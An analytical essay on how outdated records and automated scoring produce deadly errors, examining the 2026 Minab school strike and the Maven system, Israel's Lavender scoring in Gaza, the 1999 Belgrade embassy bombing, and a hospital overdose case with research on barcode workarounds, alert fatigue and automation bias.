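### Checks that could have stopped the strike

Commanders have a legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and Human Rights Watch believes the United States violated it in Minab. American procedure also offers target vetting, a separate, optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started vetting them.

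Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI programme, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund profession that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could already hardly find people for the jobs. A command without enough trained targeteers will struggle to do the verification he expects when the target list is long.

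*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that reviewers usually recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel and picks out changes. But a reviewer who has only an old picture and a matching label has little reason to suspect that the site has changed, and so little reason to request the comparison that would have revealed the fence. Running the comparison on every target, or on every target with old imagery, would solve this problem.

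There may have been grounds to suspect the intelligence used in Minab. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Three sources described messages telling senior officials that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' summary of CNN's report. Two said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war.

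This is the most serious allegation in the case, and it rests entirely on anonymous sources. If it is true, the people who relied on the record knew how old it was and decided not to wait, so a date on the record would not have helped.

It would help to know how many targets carried the warning. If only 20 did, officers could have rechecked them in an afternoon. If most did, the warning would have done little to help officers find the wrong entries, and heeding it would have meant postponing much of the first day's bombing. Postponing might well have been right, but no targeting officer could have decided that alone, because it would have been a decision about when to start the war.

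### Cuts to civilian protection

Some of the people who might have raised the matter had already lost their jobs. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One of its tasks was updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools, churches and mosques that the military should not hit. That work stopped when Hegseth cut the centre's staff, according to Bryant, who ran its assessments of civilian harm. He also said that people there already knew the lists were out of date, so the problem predated the cuts.

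A no-strike list can go out of date just as a target list can. If a naval building becomes a school and nobody updates either list, the target list will wrongly include it and the no-strike list will wrongly omit it. A planner who compares the two will find no conflict. It is unknown whether the Minab school was on the no-strike list.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises details of the investigators' findings that Bloomberg published in September. The Pentagon's civilian-harm units lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command shrank from ten to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even ten people could not have thoroughly examined more than 1,000 targets in a day, but in the months before the war they might have found a school with a painted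 playground beside a naval base.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported on these cuts in May 2026. The 43-page report, described in The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, found that the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which were due by the end of 2025. The department still had 133 actions to complete. The army had also stopped paying for the database that tracked civilian casualties. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts raised the risk of killing civilians.

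Bryant, whom the Pentagon had forced out, called the report a whitewash because it left out that the department had set out to close the whole operation. He has a grievance, but he is also a well-informed witness, and the inspector general confirmed much of what he had described. Neither his account nor the inspector general's findings show that a fully staffed office would have prevented this strike.

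### What happened to the lessons

After a wrong strike, the military has to correct the entry for that building and look for other entries that are wrong for the same reason. An old database with an unconnected note probably has other errors of this type.

CNN's sources described obstacles to this wider correction. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages, and the third is a full review of the relevant imagery and intelligence, usually by DIA. The first two stages were complete within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to their accounts. The sources thought these accounts could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes.

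A US official disagreed, telling CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at once. The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA review of this type had contradicted Trump's account of the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 strikes. Airwars had recorded more than 300 such incidents in Iran. Its figure includes unconfirmed reports and Israeli strikes, so it is not a count of American targeting errors. But with the Pentagon's own tracking database closed, Cooper's figure reflects how the military was looking for civilian casualties more than how often it was wrong.

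### What the Maven Smart System does

Officers planned the strikes with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir, the maker of ELITE, builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to use AI to analyse drone footage and other intelligence. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. It shows them together on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and an officer can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles within range, choose between them and pass on the order without leaving the program.

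Before this, officers moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army unit of about 20 people with Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. During the first 24 hours in Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before.

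CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its figures support the claim about speed but do not include how often the labels on the map were right. Putting 179 sources on one screen makes it easier to see when two of them disagree about a building. But the 2019 note was in a tool with no link to the target database, and there is no public evidence that it was among Maven's sources.

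Maven also uses large language models to search and summarise documents. At the time it used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced, according to Palantir's technology chief in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude probably did not find the Minab target, because the naval base was a fixed site, and former military leaders told Albergotti that such sites come from a target list the United States has compiled over decades. Officials also told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets.

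### How much automation had to do with it

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they think overlooked changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. They think a computer would have been less likely to make this mistake. The officials who briefed The New York Times also doubted that new technology was the cause. Both articles appeared in March, before the reports of the 2019 note. The note changes the argument somewhat, because at least one analyst had seen what the others missed, and the connection between two computer systems had failed.

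In a 2026 essay for the Guardian, Kevin Baker blames a process that the military had sped up until nobody deliberated. He thinks it matters little whether a language model chose the school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a longer history of preventable mistakes by the military, including two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

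Bloomberg's account from September comes closest to blaming the software. Investigators found that overreliance on Maven had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Work that used to take hours took minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Several headlines presented this contributing factor as the cause, including *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* on a French technology site.

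Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers have missed. Erfan sees this as a tacit admission. Palantir could equally have been giving a shaken customer something new, and by November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described civilian protection as the focus of the company's sales pitch. Still, the function must have been feasible, and nobody had asked for it before the strike.

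These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Albergotti's sources explain how the record came to be wrong and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it. In the formula for harmful errors, N·e·(1 − c) + N·x, years of poor maintenance raised e, the share of wrong records. Maven had no part in that increase, since people updated the database by hand. Haste and misplaced trust in the software may then have lowered c, the interception rate. Nobody was checking the age of the intelligence if staff thought Maven did it and Palantir thought the military did.

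Maven's largest effect may have been on N, the number of actions. If e and c stay the same and the military strikes ten times as many targets in a day, it also strikes ten times as many wrongly labelled ones. But c is likely to fall, because the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each target. The additional targets may also have worse records than the first hundred. DIA had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so the entries for naval sites were probably among those it maintained least.

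The evidence for a drop in c is weaker than the evidence for a bad record. Some officers expected a warning from Maven, but this does not show that they would otherwise have checked the site themselves. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so there is no group of similar strikes without it to compare. For other wars, the records may not exist. Airwars reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether a particular strike, such as one that killed a student in Iraq in 2024, relied on machine learning. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of the system in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

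### Belgrade, 1999

In an earlier American strike, stale data led to the wrong target without any AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and gave the military the position of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead. The bombs hit the embassy and killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

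The Minab label had once been true, whereas the Belgrade label was always wrong because the embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters. The two cases are otherwise much alike. In both, an intelligence agency supplied a false description of a building, the officers who received it assumed it had been checked, and the weapons hit the building they were aimed at. The use of Maven in the Minab strike is therefore not enough to show that Maven caused it.

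In 1999 George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", and that it had suffered because his staff had too much else to do. The military they supplied with targets could strike far fewer in a day than it can now.

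## How scoring turns uncertain labels into a target list

In Minab and Belgrade, people had written the building descriptions that the military relied on. A scoring system can generate a description itself. It compares a person whom no analyst has investigated with people already on file, and if the resemblance is strong enough, that person goes on a list.

The best-known example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war. By their account, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, about 10% of them wrongly,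 and an officer might spend about 20 seconds checking each one. The Israeli military denies that Lavender is a list of people to attack and says that analysts must examine every target independently.

### From known members to a score

In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool described in the lecture uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on confirmed examples of one group and a much larger number of people whose status is unknown.

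The process starts with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software looks for features that are more common among them than among other people. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander gives examples, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving often. People choose the first features, and the software later finds others. It scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the known members. The officers said that Lavender gave nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

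Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender used. If it used the book's examples, the war itself would have raised many civilians' scores. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so many families changed address, and some must have lost or replaced their phones on the way.

Another weakness of the method is that developers have no confirmed civilians to train it on, only known members and people who may or may not be members. An ordinary spam filter learns from both confirmed spam and confirmed genuine mail. To turn resemblance into a probability, the developers generally have to assume something about how the known members were chosen, often that they are a representative sample of all members. One of the officers, whom +972 calls B., gave a reason to doubt that assumption. Before the war, Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives,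 yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposed to be junior. A score of 80 therefore does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of membership.

### Who counted as a member

A label records what a training example is, in this case a member of an armed group. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work.

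As with the old fraud records in the British benefits system, a wrong label can affect strangers' scores. Suppose the model learns from a mislabelled rescue worker who rings ambulance crews and police stations at all hours. It may raise the scores of other rescue workers, and perhaps of a hospital porter who makes similar calls. To correct the porter's score, someone would have to fix the training data, retrain the model and score everyone again, because taking the rescue worker off the list would not change it.

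Some labels are uncertain even when the facts are clear. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether someone who has left the group does. Two careful analysts could answer differently, and either answer would enter the training data as fact. Human Rights Watch notes that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. If the people who labelled the training data used a definition that broad, the model would have learned it too.

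### Phones that change hands

Lavender also gave its users phone numbers and home addresses for the people it marked, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. The link between a phone number and a person can go out of date within a day. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man. The software also marked people who had the same name and nickname as an operative.

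The officers said the only identity check they had to make for junior suspects was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer could do this by listening to the person's voice. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. B. said the check took 20 seconds per target and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

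At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts dividing the list and spending an hour on each name would need about 46 eight-hour days. In earlier wars, the officers said, the list contained only a few dozen senior commanders, and staff cross-checked the evidence on each one. If this is accurate, the military gave up a check that might have caught many of the new errors.

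Some of the officers defended the change. B. trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another thought junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. B. may be right that grieving soldiers would have chosen worse, but there are no public error rates for the older procedure.

### A threshold that moved with demand

Lowering the threshold finds more members but also marks more people who are not. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes the same trade-off in facial recognition, where a stricter threshold prevents false matches but misses more true ones. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many people to list wrongly for each member found.

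According to B., demand for targets influenced that decision. Commanders shouted for more, and on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the military defined an operative more broadly, he said, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and the number changed all the time.

The pressure may have come from the top. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. These totals fit B.'s description, but they include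 buildings, so they do not show where anyone set Lavender's threshold.

Lowering the threshold can make a man a target without any change in his record. If he scores 75, dropping the threshold from 80 to 70 puts him on the list.

### Why a small error rate can spoil a list

In an example with invented numbers, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. The base rate, the share of adults who are members, is 3%. A scoring system finds 90% of the members, or 27,000 people. Its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly marks as members.

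| False positive rate | Members on the list | Non-members on the list | Total | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27,000 | 2,910 | 29,910 | 90% |
| 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 | 74% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 29,100 | 56,100 | 48% |

With a 1% false positive rate, the system correctly clears 99% of non-members, yet more than a quarter of the people on its list are non-members. The reason is the same as for the false alerts from plate readers, since there are about 32 non-members for every member. If b is the base rate, d the share of members the system finds and f the false positive rate, then:

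share of the list that is right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Lowering the threshold adds people who are much less likely to be members than those already on the list. Suppose the system starts in the first row of the table, and the lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 93% and the false positive rate from 0.3% to 1%. The list grows by 7,690 people, of whom only 900 are members. This means 88% of the additions are wrong, although the full list is still 74% right. An officer who knew only the overall figure would badly overestimate the accuracy of the additions.

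The reported figures for Gaza are hard to reconcile. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. A list of 37,000 that was 90% right would contain 33,300 members. This is possible because Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, but the software would have had to find most of the fighters in Gaza, including junior ones whom Israel had not been tracking. It seems more likely that the 90% figure came from a stricter threshold than the 37,000 did, or that the list defined members more broadly than the estimates did.

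### What the 90% measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90% of the results correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the system. The sample was large enough to give a useful estimate, since with 300 names chance alone would usually move the result by no more than three or four percentage points. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were wrongly marked.

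The result also depends on what the staff compared the names with. If they used the same loose definition of an operative as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If they used the same phone records, they could have mistaken a man with a second-hand phone for its previous owner. In either case they would have checked only whether the labels matched, and the errors they missed would have counted towards the 90%. +972's article first says that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", and later that the other 10% were not members of the military wing at all. These are different criteria, since a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

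Suppose the staff check 1,000 names and confirm 900. Of those 900, 100 are police or rescue workers whom the definition included, and 40 are men using phones that once belonged to members. Only 760 of the 1,000 are members of an armed group, so the true error rate is 24%, although the check found 10%. The staff could also have rejected real members for lack of evidence, so the true rate could be below 10%. But errors that the model and the staff share can only make the system look more accurate than it is.

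The measurement also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. In the invented example, lowering the threshold cut the share of correct entries on the list from 90% to 74%. Unless someone had drawn a new sample, officers would have kept quoting 90%.

### The military's account and later evidence

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. According to a longer IDF explanation (2024, last updated October 2026), an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Under this procedure, a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF also states that its tools reduce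 errors, but gives no figures.

The denial that the military tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. The speaker, a serving commander, described ranking people and choosing a threshold, and his slides showed a machine that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He also said that people make the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's account.

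The dispute over review is harder to settle, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that both accounts can be true if hurried staff used a research aid to approve targets. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He also calculated from the IDF's public statements that it struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, which he thought was too many for its lawyers to review properly.

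In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily. The calculation is also weaker as evidence about Lavender because those 100 hours came before the army, according to the officers, approved the system's sweeping use.

The officers do not entirely agree about the dates either. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said that the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. B. said that the military had killed thousands of people this way, but none of the officers said how many of the 37,000 people marked by Lavender it attacked, and no figure has been published.

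The many later publications have added only limited independent evidence. Human Rights Watch contributed the most. It analysed the lecture and the book, and confirmed that the military uses a tool that tracks when a target arrives at a location.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), credits journalists with revealing what data Israel holds on Gaza's residents. Andersin's article takes its figures from +972 but changes "as many as 37,000" to "at least 37,000". She warns that the reporting is limited and hard to verify. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, likewise concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

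In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The original account drew on six interviews. The film strengthens the case but does not independently confirm it, because the same journalist gathered the testimony, the soldiers are again anonymous, and Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, write that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations.

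### "Where's Daddy?"

To bomb a person on a list, an air force also needs his location. The officers described several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", that tracked marked people by their phones and sent an alert when one of them entered his family home. After an alert, an officer marked the house for bombing. The officers said the military preferred to attack junior suspects at home because they were easier to find there. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

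Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place. The usual methods locate a phone from nearby masts or its GPS. In Gaza, the war had damaged the network and cut off the electricity people needed to charge their phones.

Even a correct location soon goes out of date. B. said that aircraft came at 5 a.m. to bomb the houses officers had marked. Suppose an officer marks a house at 10 p.m., and 2% of the targets still at home leave each hour. By 5 a.m., about 13% have left (1 − 0.98⁷). If 90% of the names are also right, and the two types of error are independent, a member is at home in 78% of the strikes.

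According to +972, on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb hit, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Abraham and Szor now write that this happened "in many cases", but neither account gives a number.

The errors may not be independent, because one phone can cause several of them. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the score based on the phone's history applies to the brother. The tracking program sends its alert when the brother comes home, and the officer who listens to the line hears a man's voice. Each step seems to support the one before, but all of them depend on the outdated link between the phone and its first owner.

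Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reports that officers in the documentary said picking up the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone was also enough for an airstrike. The military did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the film. A child who can see her father is better evidence of his location than a phone mast, but her words show only that a father has come home. Whether he is a militant still depends on the earlier record.

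### Deaths that better data would not have prevented

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

Suppose 100 strikes each kill the man on the list and ten relatives, and ten of the men were listed by mistake. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect list would have prevented 110 of these deaths, or about 11%. The other 900 people die in houses where the record was right, so most of the harm in this example comes from the decision to bomb family homes.

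Abraham and Szor go further and argue that the killing was intentional, so whether the target was at home hardly mattered. Ben Daniel also thinks the main danger was scale, because AI supplied targets fast enough to carry out a policy that the army's older procedures could not have sustained. The officers' account supports the point about scale. They describe a list that grew from a few dozen commanders to tens of thousands of people, which put more families at risk even where every name was correct.

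## Why later checks confirm the record instead of testing it

Hospital staff usually have longer to check an order than the 20 seconds per name that the Lavender officers described, and they can see the patient. But in 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist, a robot and a nurse with a barcode scanner had all handled the order. The boy, Pablo Garcia, had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, later interviewed staff involved and centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

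### How 160 mg became 38½ tablets

Garcia had come in for a colonoscopy and needed Septra, a common antibiotic. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes how the pharmacist asked the doctor to change her order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen kept the original order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which according to EyeWorld was the default for children under 40 kg. The order now called for one tablet per kilogram, and the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, so it came to about 38.5 tablets.

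The mistake arose while the doctor was acting on a human check that had worked. The pharmacist had noticed that the first order needed changing, and changing it meant entering the dose again. After that, the new order went through these checks:

| Check | What it compared | With what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The dose | A safe limit for the drug | Overdose warning, dismissed |
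| Alert to the pharmacist | The dose | A safe limit for the drug | Overdose warning, dismissed |
| Packing robot | The tablets it picked | The order | Match |
| Pharmacy technicians | The package's destination | The ward's bin | Match |
| Barcode scan | The patient and the tablets | The medication record, filled in from the order | Match |
| Nurse | The number of tablets | Her own experience | Doubt, then acceptance |

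UCSF had installed the robot in 2010 at a cost of $7 million. On his blog Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes a pharmacist who told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate. The robot packed exactly what the order said, including the overdose. Carr thinks a person would almost certainly have noticed it, and he is probably right. A pharmacist had already dismissed a warning about this order, but that pharmacist had seen a number on a screen. Someone packing the dose by hand would have had to count out 38 tablets and cut another in half.

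The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the scan confirmed the dose. She thought the boy might be in a research programme. The tablets filled half a cup, but Garcia's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object either.

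Levitt doubted whether the order made sense, but the scan could show only that the tablets matched it. PSNet's *Right Place, Right Drug, Wrong Strength* explains that a bedside scan sets off an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time differs from the medication record; here, all four matched.

A single case doesn't show how often this happens. Wachter himself said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

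### What barcode scanning prevents

Scanners are good at catching mistakes nurses make when giving drugs. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, compared units of a teaching hospital before and after it introduced scanning and an electronic medication record. Observers watched 14,041 doses being given, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 copied orders.

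| Error rate | Without scanning | With scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving a drug, except timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors of this type | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying an order | 6.1% | 0% |

Doses given too early or too late also became 27% less common, though the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not clearly change. The hospital did not assign units to scanning at random, so other changes may have contributed. The size of the improvement is still plausible, because a scanner adds a check at the bedside, where the Boston hospitals of 1993 had almost none. Copying errors probably disappeared because staff no longer copied orders by hand.

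All these figures measure how accurately staff copied and carried out what a doctor had ordered. By that standard, Levitt gave Garcia the correct dose. Scanning reduces errors in copying and carrying out orders, but not errors in the doctor's original order.

The check also depends on what the nurse scans. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues followed nurses on their rounds, interviewed staff at five American hospitals and analysed a month of computer logs from four of them. They found 15 ways staff worked around the scanner. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorframes, trolleys or their own belts, or wore several on one sleeve. Others scanned one packet repeatedly instead of every packet in a dose.

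Scanning the wristband on a patient's arm connects the order to the person in the bed. If someone scans a copy of the wristband on the doorframe instead, the computer will confirm the match even if a different patient is in the bed. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label on a drug and copied the label from the order entry system instead, so the computer compared the order with itself. It also cites a more recent observational study in which scanning problems were still rampant.

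In the logs that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the barcode scanner for 10.3% of roughly 308,000 doses. Carelessness explains little of this. In 77% of the overrides, the nurse recorded that the barcode would not scan, without saying why, and in another 16% the drug had no readable barcode. Sometimes the barcode was under a label that reminded staff to scan it.

Nurses also had to override alarms to give correct doses. If a patient needed 4 mg of morphine and the ward had only 10 mg syringes, scanning the syringe set off an overdose alarm. A nurse who overrides this alarm every day learns that it usually means the syringe holds more than the prescribed dose.

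### Why clinicians click warnings away

The two alerts about Garcia's dose were correct, and they were better checks than the scan because they compared the dose with a limit that did not come from the order. Wachter, in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, attributes their dismissal to the number of other alerts. In one month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up warnings and its pharmacists received 160,000. The pharmacists' total averages about one every 16 seconds, day and night. The doctor had a long list of tasks and took the warning for another needless alert. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

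Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings. PSNet reports that clinicians override the vast majority of warnings in order entry systems, even critical ones, and that the problem gets worse as they see more alerts. Most overrides are reasonable, because most alerts have no clinical importance.

Individual rules make the reasons clearer. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports that doctors overrode 67.9% of warnings about the amount of fluid used to dissolve a drug, the highest rate for any type of rule. Pharmacists explained that many of these patients had conditions such as kidney or heart failure, which made it reasonable to use less fluid than the drug's fact sheet required. In these cases, doctors overrode the warning because they considered conditions that the rule left out.

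Extra warnings can make patients less safe. Suppose doctors place 100 dangerous orders, and a sensitive rule flags 95 of them along with 9,405 harmless orders. Only 1% of the warnings are for dangerous orders. If doctors are so used to closing warnings that they read one in ten, they catch about 10 of the dangerous orders. A narrower rule flags 60 dangerous orders and 540 harmless ones, so one warning in ten is for a dangerous order. If doctors now read half the warnings, they catch 30 dangerous orders, three times as many as before, even though the rule flags fewer of them. The same may be true of the database warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike.

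The evidence that hospitals can achieve this gain is thin. PSNet describes a programme in the American veterans' health system that taught doctors to manage their alerts and applied several of the usual remedies, which include removing trivial alerts, ranking the rest by severity and interrupting doctors only for serious ones. The number of alerts fell by a small but meaningful amount, but this does not show that errors fell. In another project, investigators reviewed antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and found overdoses that had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the data to remove some useless alerts. According to PSNet, there is no consensus yet on the best approach, and software developers have been reluctant to delete alerts for fear of lawsuits.

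Another option is to make a warning harder to dismiss. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for prescribing to children that requires doctors to retype any dose that exceeds a limit. This should catch a mistyped digit. It might not have helped Garcia, because his doctor believed 160 was the right number and could have typed it again. Having to confirm 38½ tablets would have been a better test, since she would have had to picture the dose.

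Even a dose limit may rely on the record it is supposed to test. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* concerns software that calculates children's doses from their weight and does the arithmetic correctly even when the weight is wrong. Suppose a child weighs 10 kg, or 22 pounds, and someone enters 22 in the field for kilograms. At 20 mg/kg, the software recommends 440 mg instead of 200 mg. An alert that divides the dose by the recorded weight gets 20 mg/kg, so it doesn't fire. No calculation from the chart would reveal the error, so someone would have to weigh the child to find it.

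Sometimes the software has no dose limit. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP’s Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a Canadian near miss in which a doctor who rarely ordered insulin saw "U-100", a strength of insulin, and mistook it for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy's software had no dose limits for insulin, and nothing prompted the pharmacist to look at the order more closely.

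### Experiments with wrong advice

Alerts interrupt people after they have made a decision, but increasingly, software suggests the decision and a person approves it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Although every radiologist could see the mammogram, a wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying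 these figures to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of those 40 suggestions were wrong.

The effect may depend less on machines than its name suggests. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made doctors less accurate regardless of the label. If so, replacing a program with a trusted colleague would not by itself make an approver more critical.

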